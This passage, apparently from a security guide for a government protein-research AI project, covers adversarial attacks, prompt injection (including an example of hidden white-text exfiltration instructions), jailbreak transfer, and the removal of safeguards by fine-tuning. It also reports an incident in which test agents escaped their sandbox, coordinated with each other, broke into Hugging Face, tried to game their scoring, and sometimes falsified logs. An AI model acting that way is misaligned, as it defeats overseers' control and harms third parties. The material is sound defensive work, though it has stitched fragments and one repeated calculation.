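The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker could change one number by just under 0.64, or each of 300,000 numbers by about 0.001, without altering the answer. The FGSM example changed each of 300,000 numbers by 0.01, a distance of about 5.5, so this guarantee wouldn't cover it.

Smoothing is also expensive to run, because the operator has to estimate *p* by running the model on many noisy copies of each input. If the model gives the same answer for 920 of 1,000 copies, the operator can be 95% confident that *p* is at least 0.9, but those 1,000 runs raise the cost of a query from a tenth of a cent to $1. More noise widens the guarantee only if the model can still recognise the input, and accuracy usually falls as σ rises.

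The guarantee means that the smoothed model gives the same answer for similar inputs, even if that answer is wrong. The formula applies to choices between classes, such as "stable" and "unstable", so a model that forecasts temperature needs a different version. The guarantee also applies only in the space where the operator added the noise. If swapping one amino acid moves the protein's embedding by more than 0.64, the guarantee doesn't cover a single mutation. Builders should measure that distance before they apply smoothing.

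### Checking inputs and answers

Simple input checks reject values outside a plausible range or readings that disagree with nearby sensors. They require few resources and stop clumsy attacks. Imgrund and colleagues tested a more demanding check that looks for extra noise, assuming that the defender knows the natural noise exactly, which no weather service does. The check detected two older attack methods more than 95% of the time in all but one case, but it detected their own attack only about 3% of the time for wind and temperature, and 0.2% for rain.

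Checking the answer can work better, because some physical laws are easy to test even when they are hard to solve. In a power grid, the power flowing into each bus has to equal the power flowing out. Parker calculated how badly the network's predictions broke this rule:

| Inputs | Average imbalance | Largest imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Adversarial inputs | 0.3 | 0.6 |
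| Ordinary test cases, including outages | 0.7 | 1.8 |

The smallest imbalance among the adversarial inputs was 0.1, so an operator who rejected anything above 0.05 would have caught them all. The same limit would also reject many of the ordinary test cases, because Parker trained the network only on a complete grid but also tested it on grids with broken connections. The check can't distinguish an attack from an ordinary model error. This hardly matters for safety, because the answer is wrong either way and the operator should solve the full equations instead. But rejecting these cases makes the fast model least useful during an outage, when operators most need quick results.

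Power-flow equations determine nearly all of the answer, so an attacker can change little without violating them. In most sciences, the known laws determine only part of the answer. A forecast of a false storm can still conserve mass and energy, and in the Cyclone Amphan attack, the forecast storm seemed to fade naturally over the sea.

Forecasters could compare the AI model's forecasts with those of a trusted numerical simulation. Imgrund and colleagues point out that checking only forecasts of extreme weather would miss an attack that hides a storm, because the calm forecast would never trigger the check. They add that a disagreement doesn't prove an attack, since the AI model sometimes gets a forecast right before the simulation does.

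Random checks would partly solve the problem of hidden storms. Suppose an attacker has to conceal a storm for two and a half days, with a new forecast every 12 hours, and the weather service runs the simulation for a random fifth of its forecasts. The chance of checking at least one of the five altered forecasts is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

Someone still has to decide which result to believe. A safe rule for warnings is to prepare for the more dangerous forecast until a forecaster has checked the original observations, though this would cause more false alarms.

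Laboratory measurement is the trusted reference for a protein's stability, because no equation or simulation is as reliable. The model's builders could therefore require a measurement before a prediction enters a shared database or a large experiment depends on it.

### The Mjölnir testbed

Few research groups can run these attacks themselves. In April 2026 DOE and Lawrence Livermore launched the Mjölnir AI Testbed for models used in energy operations, planning and grid management. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory Launch AI Testbed* (2026), users upload a model and run a range of adversarial tests on it. The results indicate how likely the model is to behave incorrectly or unsafely or to expose sensitive data, and how it performs when something fails or an attacker gets in. Users can also compare models to see which is most robust and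 by how much.

A second testbed, Stormbreaker, followed in July for language models and agents. According to the Department of Energy's *CESER Releases New Testbed to Advance LLM and Agentic AI Evaluation* (2026), testers can change one part of a system at a time, such as its instructions or tools, and measure the effect, or they can make a task steadily harder until the model fails.

DOE doesn't seem to have published results from either testbed. FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations* reports none for Mjölnir. The announcements also omit which input changes the tests allow and how many attempts they make, and a robustness score means little without both. A project that wants to cite a Mjölnir result in a contract should ask for those details and the model's accuracy on unaltered inputs.

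Mjölnir is meant for the energy sector. Research institutions can apply to use it, but the protein project can't count on getting access. Uploading a model also creates another copy of its weights to protect. That is acceptable for the public version, but the controlled version's builders would do better to run the tests on the laboratory's own protected server.

### Would anyone bother?

It is reasonable to doubt that anyone would go to this trouble to fool a research model. A criminal gains nothing from a false prediction about an enzyme, and the laboratory experiment that follows will probably expose the error. Stealing a password is also easier than calculating gradients. Imgrund and colleagues think attacks like theirs are probably beyond typical cybercriminals and would suit well-resourced groups, such as states.

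The doubt is stronger for models that only suggest what to study next than for models whose answers control equipment. The University of Arkansas' *DOE Funds U of A Research to Safeguard the AI* (2026) describes a $750,000 Genesis project to find and defend against attacks that manipulate a model's inputs in power grids, where a small error in protective equipment can grow into a widespread outage. Qinghua Li's team plans to test whole chains of connected models, because one model's wrong output becomes the next one's input. DOE had not formally made the award when the university announced it in August.

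Research models can also move into practical use quickly. According to MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid*, an Argonne manager said in November that a new grid model from the national laboratories had run calculations in demonstration projects 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. Utilities would have an obvious reason to want such a model.

Attackers have a motive to manipulate models that inform safety decisions, even when no machine is involved. An attack that hides a storm from a forecast could delay an evacuation, and one that makes a model label a harmless mutation as harmful could lead to unnecessary treatment. If the protein model's predictions go into a public database, other groups may train on them, and an error caused by one altered sequence can reach laboratories that never used the model.

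Some attackers may also be ordinary users with something to gain. Suppose the project gives scarce instrument time to the 50 sequences with the highest predicted stability. A researcher could try small variations on a sequence until one scored well, without thinking of it as an attack. The researcher wouldn't need to steal the model's weights, and each attempt would cost a tenth of a cent. The builders could discourage this by rescoring the leading candidates with a different method and reserving some instrument time for sequences chosen at random.

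Robustness tests are useful even without an attacker. In Parker's experiment, the network violated the power-balance rule more severely on ordinary outages than on the inputs he designed to fool it. A team that searches for its model's worst errors will also find the ones that researchers would otherwise discover by accident.

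## Limiting what AI agents can do with tools and instruments

Altered text can make an agent take a harmful action, not just give a wrong answer as a model might when given an altered protein sequence. For example, a biochemist might ask the project's agent to collect published melting temperatures for a family of enzymes. One of the papers contains an instruction for any AI system to put the user's unpublished sequences into a web address and open it, written in white type on a white page so that she would never notice it. The agent's language model receives this instruction in the same stream of text as her request and may follow it.

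Prompt injection of this kind works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Computers once had a similar weakness, and operating systems reduced it by marking areas of memory as data, which the processor will not run as instructions. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) makes this comparison and notes that language models have no widely adopted equivalent. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has concluded that the problem may be impossible to remove completely, according to *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a submission to NIST by the Washington think tank FDD.

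An agent that ignored every instruction in a document would be much less useful. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of an agent that learns to use a programming interface by following instructions on a web page. The methods section of a scientific paper is also a list of instructions, and the agent's task is often to follow them.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

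An attacker can steal the biochemist's sequences only if one workflow combines private data, content the project doesn't control, and a way to send data out. The Department of Energy advises removing one of the three, and the builders can choose which.

| Remove | How the agent would work | What a hidden instruction could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Private data | It reads papers in a session that can't open project files | Put false temperatures in the summary |
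| Untrusted content | It works only on files the team has reviewed | Little, unless a reviewed file contains text copied from outside |
| The way out | It has no network connection, and only the biochemist sees its answer | Change files or waste computing time |

An AI agent can leak data without an email account by requesting a web page whose address contains the stolen text. Builders can have a separate program fetch papers by catalogue number from approved publishers, so that the agent never writes a web address itself.

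They could also split the work between two agents. One reads the papers and fills in a table of temperatures, with no access to private data. The other compares the table with the unpublished sequences, with no network connection. The table should accept only numbers and catalogue references, because a free-text column could carry the hidden sentence to the second agent.

None of these options prevents every kind of damage. An instruction in untrusted content can make the agent overwrite the partner's measurements as long as the agent has permission to write, so the builders also have to limit the agent's other powers.

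### How often hidden instructions work

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to plant instructions in material that agents would read. They succeeded 8,648 times, at least once against each of the 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

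If each of the project's 2,000 researchers had an agent that encountered one such attack, about ten agents would follow it at the lowest rate and 170 at the highest. The real number could be lower, because the contestants saw the agent's earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for. It could also be higher, because the rates include failed drafts, and a real attacker would publish only the version that worked best. The models date from 2025, but the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) states that the organisers have repeated the competition, most recently in August 2026.

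Most attacks counted as successful only if they also left no sign in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, an agent marked an email about a critical deadline as read and then gave its user a normal-looking summary of the inbox. The agent's log would show this, but Dziemian and colleagues consider such logs too long and complicated for people to check effectively.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that work through a command line, as an agent submitting supercomputer jobs would. The researchers hid instructions in files, program output and other material that the agents met during long tasks. Across 19 models, the attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average, with a range from 3.2% to 41.9%. The agents openly refused in no more than 1% of runs.

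The same researchers tried several defences on a subset of cases where attacks had succeeded 58.2% of the time. Filters designed to catch unsafe chat messages lowered the rate to about 44%. Adding warnings to the agent's own instructions took very little work and cut the rate to 14.3%, though it also made some models less useful.

An AI agent's vulnerability to planted instructions depends heavily on the model it uses. In *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), instructions planted in technical documents worked 10.7% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5 and between 84% and 90% of the time on three small open models. Those open models are fairly old, so newer ones may do better, but a laboratory that runs an open model to keep its data in-house should still test it for this weakness before connecting any tools. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that automated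 attackers that adapt to their target got through to even the most robust models tested.

### Separating instructions from data

Some designs try to make the agent safe even when its language model is fooled. One of the best known is CaMeL, which would handle the biochemist's request in three steps:

1. A planning model sees only her request and writes a short program that fetches the papers, extracts a temperature from each and saves the results.
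2. A reading model, which has no tools, reads each paper and returns the temperature.
3. Ordinary software runs the program, keeps track of where each value came from and can block forbidden uses of it.

The hidden sentence reaches only the reading model. That model might return a false temperature, but it can't add a step to the program.

The protection can fail when several agents work together, as they do in Livermore's plans for Genesis. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, built a system in which one agent using CaMeL read a database of job applicants and another, also using CaMeL, sent a summary to a colleague. A hidden instruction in the database still made the second agent email the applicants' details to an outside address, because the coordinating agent had pasted the summary into its request to the second agent, which treated the pasted text as part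 of its instructions. The researchers fixed this by passing data between agents through a separate channel that the planning model can't read.

In tests of five models on a set of office, banking and travel tasks, attacks succeeded on average 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the separate channel. The loss in usefulness was measured on another set of 112 professional tasks.

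| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL in each agent | With the separate channel too |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88.4% | 67.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.2% | 64.3% | 48.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 55.4% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 64.3% | 20.5% | 26.8% |

Using CaMeL in each agent lowered performance by 21.6 percentage points on average, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data. For example, if a paper gave its temperatures in a separate file, a program that hadn't allowed for this would miss them.

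Some agents also returned data for something similar when they couldn't find data for the requested equipment or dates, and the program carried on. This failure would be worse in science, where it could put a temperature from the wrong enzyme in the biochemist's table. The program should therefore check that each result matches the request.

The finding of zero successful attacks needs some caution because GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed against it. Their software can also miss some indirect ways that untrusted data influences a program. Other designs involve a similar trade-off. Task Shield, which checks whether each action serves the user's goal, had a reported attack success rate of about 2% and completed about 70% of tasks, according to *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026).

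For the protein project, separation suits routine jobs that a program can plan in advance, such as collecting temperatures. Separation would limit open-ended exploration more, so the builders could allow such exploration in sessions that contain no private data.

### DOE's rules for project teams

The Department of Energy's *AI Security and Safety* sets out rules to limit the damage when a model follows a hidden instruction. It advises Genesis teams but does not authorise any use of data. A team with permission to use an agent still needs permission to give it a particular dataset.

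Teams should begin with read-only access and the simplest system that can do the task, because each added tool is one more that a hidden instruction could cause the model to misuse. They should also keep authorisation outside the model, for example by setting the file system to refuse deletions regardless of the model's output. A prompt such as "never delete files" is less reliable because other text the model reads can override it.

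FDD similarly argues that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which somebody allowed an agent to do something it should never have been able to do. It gives no figures for "most", but the idea is useful for writing requirements because builders can specify and test what a language model's account is able to do, even though they can't guarantee what the model will do.

That account should belong to the agent. If the agent runs under the biochemist's login, it can reach everything she can, and nobody can tell from the log which actions were hers and which were the agent's. DOE recommends separate credentials that cover only the task and soon expire, which limits the damage if someone steals one, as with the gateway's keys. FDD adds that federal security controls assume each logged action can be traced to somebody, which becomes difficult when agents start other agents. So each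 new agent also needs its own identity, linked to the person who started the task.

The department calls blocking unexpected outbound connections one of the most effective controls against data theft. The list of permitted destinations has to be short and specific. It should exclude sites where anyone can upload files, because an attacker can open an account there and collect whatever the agent uploads.

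The table applies these rules to the example agent. The numbers are illustrative, and a chip-hour is one hour on one accelerator.

| Action | Allowed without asking | Allowed with approval | Hard limit per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Papers from the fetching program, and public data | Unpublished data, approved by its owner, in a session with no network | 200 papers |
| Write | New files in a temporary folder | Changes to shared data, approved by its owner | 500 files |
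| Submit job | Approved programs, up to 5 chip-hours each | Larger jobs, approved by the principal investigator | 10 jobs and 50 chip-hours |
| Send | Nothing | Each message, approved by the researcher | One recipient per approval |
| Change instrument | Nothing, though it may propose settings and simulate them | Each setting, approved by the instrument's operator | The range fixed in the instrument's own controls |

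DOE also wants a person to approve software installations and changes to permissions. The example agent needs neither, so the builders can block both.

### Approvals that people actually read

Asking a person to approve every action would probably be less safe than using the table. If an agent asked 60 times a day and each request took two minutes to check, the biochemist would spend two hours a day checking them. Nearly all the requests would be harmless, so she would soon start approving them without reading. If she reads one request in ten, a harmful one has a 90% chance of getting through, even if she recognises every bad request she reads.

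The Department of Energy advises teams in this position to tighten the agent's permissions so that fewer actions need approval. With the permissions in the table, the biochemist might see four requests a day, which would take eight minutes to review.

The person approving an agent's action also needs to see what the action is. A prompt such as "Submit the analysis job?" gives her almost no information, whereas the program's name, input files, destination and cost would let her notice something odd. The software that will carry out the action should produce this description, because a model influenced by a hidden instruction may describe a harmful action as routine. The approval should cover only that action with those details, so the agent must get new approval if it later changes the destination, for example.

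### Limits and an outside means of stopping

Approvals don't help when an agent repeats a permitted action thousands of times. DOE therefore tells teams to cap things like running time, cost, retries, submitted jobs and changed files. The workflow should stop when it reaches a limit, without asking the model whether to continue, because a model following a hidden instruction may well continue.

Limits let a project know in advance how much it could lose. At $2 per chip-hour, a faulty loop that occupied 1,000 accelerators for a 60-hour weekend would cost $120,000. Under the table's limit of 50 chip-hours, the project could lose at most $100 on one task.

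The team also needs a way to stop the agent without relying on the model, such as ending its process or disabling its account. On a supercomputer, ending the process isn't enough, because jobs the agent has already submitted stay in the scheduler's queue, possibly at another laboratory. The operators should be able to cancel every job under the agent's name at every site, which is another reason to give the agent its own identity.

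The department's guidance after an incident is to stop the workflow, revoke any exposed credentials, preserve the evidence and report the event. The team should not restart it until somebody has reviewed the cause, the impact and the correction.

### Keeping instrument safety out of the agent's reach

An interlock is a device that blocks a dangerous action whatever command the software sends, such as a switch that shuts off an X-ray beam when someone opens the door. The Department of Energy wants interlocks, limits and emergency stops to stay in hardware or in control logic that the AI system can't change. Operators must be able to take manual control at any time, and the facility should involve its safety staff before anyone connects the agent.

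Limits on instruments follow the same reasoning as file permissions, but an injury is harder to reverse than a deleted file. Suppose an agent can propose temperatures for a heating block used to test enzymes, and a separate thermostat cuts the power at 100 °C. The thermostat has no network connection, so nobody can change that limit remotely. A hidden instruction to heat the block to 300 °C would then fail even if the operator approved it by mistake.

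FDD recommends a method from Idaho National Laboratory for agents, and a facility can use it to help decide which interlocks it needs. Engineers identify the outcomes they can't accept, trace the paths that could lead to each one, and change the design to remove those paths. FDD acknowledges that the method works best for clearly defined dangers and needs to be combined with monitoring.

Interlocks protect people and equipment better than they protect results. If the agent sets the block to 60 °C when the experiment calls for 80 °C, nothing dangerous happens, but the enzyme looks more stable than it is. So the operator still has to check each setting, and the instrument should record the temperature it reached. New workflows should run in simulation first, which is easy while most Genesis instruments are not yet under AI control.

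### The July 2026 Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Nobody had told them to, and no outsider had planted instructions. OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit security flaws, and it had switched off some safeguards to see their full ability.

OpenAI describes the intended isolation in its technical report. Each agent worked in its own container, a closed-off software environment, without direct internet access. Agents got software packages from an internal service, so they never had to contact a public site. They were also supposed to work separately.

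The package service was the weak point because all the agents could reach it, many used the same credential, and it had its own internet connection for fetching packages. Agents found they could leave notes for one another there. In the first note, from May, an agent on an ordinary training task asked whether anyone had a missing protein database file. Agents also found flaws that let them reach the internet through the service's connection.

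OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In late May, a team saw agents exchanging notes and reaching the internet. Responders traced a 27 June monitoring alert to the security tests, but on-call staff advised that the tests could continue. In early July, the agents' activity crashed the package service. OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By the next day, agents had found another way out. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the report as an account of warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

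Between 11 and 13 July, agents used new security flaws and Hugging Face credentials they had found on the public internet to run programs on 41 of the site's production server processes. They also downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and linked it to the break-in the next day.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat it. Its three investigators, one from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI to read the transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says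 OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes.

Many of the agents had tasks that may have been impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks mentioned in the notes were among those 198. Agents also influenced one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that reasons that it shouldn't harm a real company's systems and pauses, and another that then posts "GO" with a six-minute deadline. DOE's guidance covers this case by instructing teams to treat messages from other agents as untrusted and to give those messages no authority of their own.

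The two investigations differ on whether the agents managed to falsify their records. METR found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained small falsifications, in which the command shown differed from the one that ran. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors ultimately see. Either way, a research platform should keep its main log on a system that agents can't write to.

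### What research platforms can change

Supercomputer centres share package services, file systems and schedulers among many projects. Each service an agent can reach is part of the barrier that confines the agent, even if nobody designed the service for security. The laboratory in the example could give its agents read-only access to a package service with no internet connection, and staff could add new packages by a separate route. Each agent would have its own credential and be unable to see other agents' requests.

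An agent that collects melting temperatures is much less likely to attack anyone than the model behind most of the break-in, an unreleased prototype that was unusually persistent and was working on hacking problems. In early experiments, OpenAI found that the tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in the company's products, though OpenAI produced that figure itself, after the break-in. But the search for the protein file began during ordinary training, so missing data can be enough to start an agent looking for ways around its limits. Builders should let the agent report that a task can't be done, and accept that as a result.

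The laboratory also needs to know which agents are running. By 23 July OpenAI had reported shutting down all work with the prototype and related models, but it found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. Hundreds of agents are planned for the Genesis platform, so its operators should keep a current list of every agent, including its model, its credentials and the person responsible for it.

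## How access control and robustness depend on each other

Access controls such as logins, quotas, locked storage and agent permissions limit who can attack the protein model, how often, and with how much knowledge of it. Robustness determines how much an attack achieves once it reaches the model.

Access control doesn't help when a registered researcher, or someone using their stolen login, asks the model for a toxin, because the gateway lets both in. A permitted user might also try to extract confidential data from the model. *Training-Data Extraction from Genomic Language Models* (2026) examines whether prompting the genome model Evo 2 with short stretches of DNA can make it continue them with sequences from its training data. If the controlled version of the protein model revealed the partner's data this way, restricting access to the original dataset would not keep that data confidential.

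Robustness can't replace access control either, because no known defence stops every attempt. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences and beat most of them. So a determined attacker will probably succeed eventually, and access control affects how long that takes.

### Attacks with and without the weights

NIST (2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send queries and read the answers. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights.

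An attacker who has the model's weights can calculate the gradient directly. An attacker without them can estimate it by changing the input slightly and comparing the scores the service returns. If the service returns only a final answer, such as "stable", the attacker has to search for the point where the answer changes. NIST reports that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. At the controlled version's limit of 20 requests a day, one account would take 50 days to send 1,000.

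*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) compared the two kinds of attack on image classifiers. The tests used 5,000 images and let each attack change every pixel by at most 4/255 of its range, or less than 2%. The table shows the results for an adversarially trained model.

| What the attacker used | Success rate |
|---|---|
| The model's own weights | 43.8% |
| Queries to the model (best method) | 16.1% |
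| Attacks built on a different model | 1.0% to 2.9% |

An ordinary model of the same design did much worse. Attacks built on a different model fooled it up to 90% of the time, so keeping its weights secret would have given little protection. Secrecy helped much more once the model was fairly robust.

Attackers can reduce that benefit by practising on robust models. One method that combines practice models with queries succeeded against a leading robust classifier 1.3% of the time with ordinary practice models and 12.6% of the time when they included robust ones. A laboratory that publishes a robust model may therefore help people attack other robust models.

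Gradients may be less useful against biological models, where an attacker has to swap whole letters. In *GenoArmory*'s tests on five DNA models, two letter-swapping methods that don't use gradients reduced accuracy by 99% and 95% on average, while a gradient method reduced it by 39%. A thief can also run the letter-swapping methods on a stolen copy. For the protein model, the main benefit of stealing the weights may be unlimited attempts that nobody can see.

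### How many attempts an attacker gets

Suppose, with invented numbers, that each attempt to get a hazardous design past the safeguards succeeds with probability 0.001, independently of the others. The gateway locks an account after 50 attempts, while someone with a stolen copy of the whole system, safeguards included, makes 10,000:

1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995%

At one attempt per second, the thief would finish in under three hours. To hold the thief to the same 5%, the builders would need safeguards that failed 1/200 as often.

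The lockout's effectiveness also depends on how well the builders vet users, because an attacker with ten accounts and 50 attempts on each would have about a 39% chance of success, up from 5% with one account.

A single average can mislead because some harmful requests are easier to get through than others. Suppose one request in 100 gets through 10% of the time and the rest never do. The average is still 0.001, but an attacker who finds the weak request has a 99.5% chance of success within 50 attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, allow for this variation. In their model, the share of harmful requests that still haven't succeeded after many attempts *N* is approximately:

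C × N^(−α)

*C* and α are numbers fitted to test results, and a smaller α means extra attempts help the attacker less. If α is 0.4, going from 50 attempts to 10,000 reduces the unsuccessful share to about an eighth of what it was, instead of almost to zero. Using 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted success rates after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. They also found that one attack was less successful than another on the first attempt but overtook it by the fifteenth, so a test with one attempt per request can miss the more dangerous method.

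Attackers can also choose among attacks. In *Antares-Smaug* (2026), a filter that cleans text before a model reads it reduced attack success by 22% when the attacker had one template, but by only 3% when the attacker could pick the best of 34 for each item. Another filter reduced it by 43% and 38% in the same two cases.

### Attacks that transfer between models

An attacker who can't steal the weights can test thousands of attacks on a similar model and send the real one only those that worked. This is possible because models trained on the same task often share weaknesses.

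Attack transfer rates vary widely. *JailBound* (2026) built attacks on an open Qwen model and found they worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 21% of the time, much less often than on several open models. At that rate, if attempts were independent, an attacker would need about five requests on average to succeed, so a limit of 50 requests would offer little protection. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports high transfer rates from an open model to closed commercial ones. Among open models, its attacks transferred better from stronger models to smaller ones than the reverse.

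Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that attacks developed on one model work better on another when the two represent text in similar ways. When they trained a practice model on the target model's answers to harmless questions, attacks built on it transferred better to the target. A filter that checks only for hazardous requests would miss someone collecting those answers, so limits on model extraction also protect the safeguards.

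The controlled version of the protein model is particularly exposed to attack because its builders made it by fine-tuning the public version. If they publish the public version's weights, attackers will have a very similar model to practise on.

### What theft or open release removes

After a theft or an open release, the gateway's controls no longer apply, and only protections inside the weights remain.

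Those protections are weak. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples has undone leading methods for making models forget hazardous knowledge. Language models resist this better when hazardous data is left out of their training, but the evidence for protein models is discouraging.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Leaving these proteins out made the larger models' predictions about mutations in viral proteins noticeably worse but hardly affected their predictions for other proteins. The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing sequences. The largest model recovered its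 lost performance in 12 to 20 hours on one H100 chip, at a cost of $47 to $79.

The cost rose with model size but would probably still be only a few hundred dollars for the 7-billion-parameter example. An attacker also needs suitable data. Many viral sequences are public but the partner's measurements are not, so keeping that dataset secret protects more than excluding viral proteins does.

Researchers also disagree about how to interpret the better results for language models. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that the resistance O'Brien and colleagues measured came from how the model's weights were arranged. Two models can give the same answers but respond differently to further training, and the paper reports using few resources to reproduce the apparent resistance in an unfiltered model. If that is right, resistance to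 one kind of fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model is safe to release.

The draft requirement on hazardous designs assumes that users go through the normal interface and send at most 50 requests per session. Someone who stole the weights could avoid both restrictions, which would make the 299 clean test sessions irrelevant. The requirement should therefore state that the test result holds only while the builders control every copy of the weights.

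Keeping the weights private doesn't always keep safeguards in place. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that researchers have also removed safeguards from a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through its owner's fine-tuning service. The protein project's gateway should not offer fine-tuning of the controlled version.

### When one failure causes another

Using several defences is most effective when they fail for different reasons. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an attacker has a 10% chance of obtaining an account and a 20% chance of defeating the safeguard. The chance of doing both is:

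P(account) × P(safeguard fails, given the account)

Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing a user's account and a 20% chance of getting past the model's safeguard. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. If the stolen account can switch the safeguard off, the second probability becomes 1 and the overall risk rises to 10%. Removing that permission from the account would cut the risk back to 2%, while halving the chance of account theft would cut it only to 5%.

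The example's gateway could easily create this problem because it checks keys, applies quotas, runs filters and keeps logs. An intruder who took over its administrator's account could disable all four. The builders should have different people control the accounts and the filters, require two people to approve any change to a filter, and send the logs to a machine that the gateway's administrators can't alter.

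Similar defences can also fail together without sharing an account. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested two AI checkers that each missed 10.5% of dangerous agent actions. Used together, they missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. An AI checker combined with a set of fixed rules missed 1.3%, close to the expected 1.4%. Nobody was adapting attacks to these defences, so the figures are weak evidence of how they would perform against a determined attacker. But they suggest that the builders would gain more by combining an AI filter with a fixed list of hazardous proteins than by adding a second AI filter.

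### Where the defences conflict

The builders have to decide how long to keep the gateway's logs. Deleting them quickly protects researchers' unpublished ideas but hides slow attacks. An attacker with 50 accounts would need 500 days to extract the controlled version, so a 90-day log would never contain more than 18% of the evidence. The builders can delete the text of requests after 90 days and keep each account's daily request counts for two years, because the counts reveal little about anyone's ideas.

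Secrecy makes a model harder to attack but also harder for outsiders to test. NIST says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case. It also describes defences that seemed strong because they hid the gradient, until researchers got around them. A model that outsiders can test only through queries may likewise look more robust than it is. The builders can let a few vetted testers use the weights inside the laboratory's enclave, though other scientists can't repeat those tests independently.

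Strict quotas also slow ordinary biology research. At 20 requests a day, a scan of 5,700 single changes to a protein would take 285 days, so registered scans need their higher quota. But 5,700 unrestricted attempts would give an attacker a 99.7% chance of at least one success, using the hypothetical 0.001 chance per attempt. The exemption should therefore cover only single changes to the named protein, and the builders should check that protein for hazards before they approve the scan.

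### A combination for the protein model

The builders could reasonably choose the following combination.

| Choice | What the builders give up |
|---|---|
| Run the public version as a service at first, then publish its weights if the capability evaluation finds nothing dangerous | Any control over the published copies |
| Limit the controlled version to 50 vetted researchers and 20 requests a day, with exceptions for registered scans | Quick, open-ended exploration |
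| Give the controlled version adversarial training, and don't let users fine-tune it | About $1,000, up to 2 percentage points of accuracy, and users' freedom to adapt the model |
| Put accounts and filters under different staff | Quick repairs when a filter wrongly blocks someone at night |
| Let vetted outsiders test the weights inside the enclave | Independent repetition of the tests |
| Delete the text of requests after 90 days | The ability to investigate older requests in detail |

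Publishing the public version is the hardest of these choices because attackers can practise on it before attacking the controlled version. But the public version is cheap to rebuild, so withholding it would give little protection. The builders could instead spend about $58,000 on separate starting weights for the controlled version, though attacks might still transfer between two models trained on the same data.

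The builders should therefore let the people testing the controlled version practise on the public weights. If the attacks they prepare succeed against the controlled version within a few requests, lowering the daily quota will help little. The builders would then have to strengthen the safeguards or give fewer people access.

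## Verifying that the requirements are met

How thoroughly an assessor can verify the protein model's defences depends on the requirement. An assessor can check whether the network blocks a large transfer by attempting one. Nobody can try every request a user might send, so the safeguard has to be tested on a sample. It is almost impossible to show that nobody has ever copied the weights, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged.

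The table covers eight requirements for the example, most of them for the controlled version.

| Requirement | Kind of evidence | Test | Evidence to keep | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No more than 1 MB a day leaves the system | Inspection | Testers try to move a 14 GB dummy file out by every route on the network plan | Settings, and traffic records from a separate device | A route missing from the plan |
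| Two people approve every copy of the weights | Inspection | One administrator tries alone on each machine | Logged refusals | Approvers who don't read requests |
| Access ends when a project does | Inspection | Testers compare live accounts and keys with project lists, and try old keys | Both lists, and logged refusals | People who have left but whom a project still lists |
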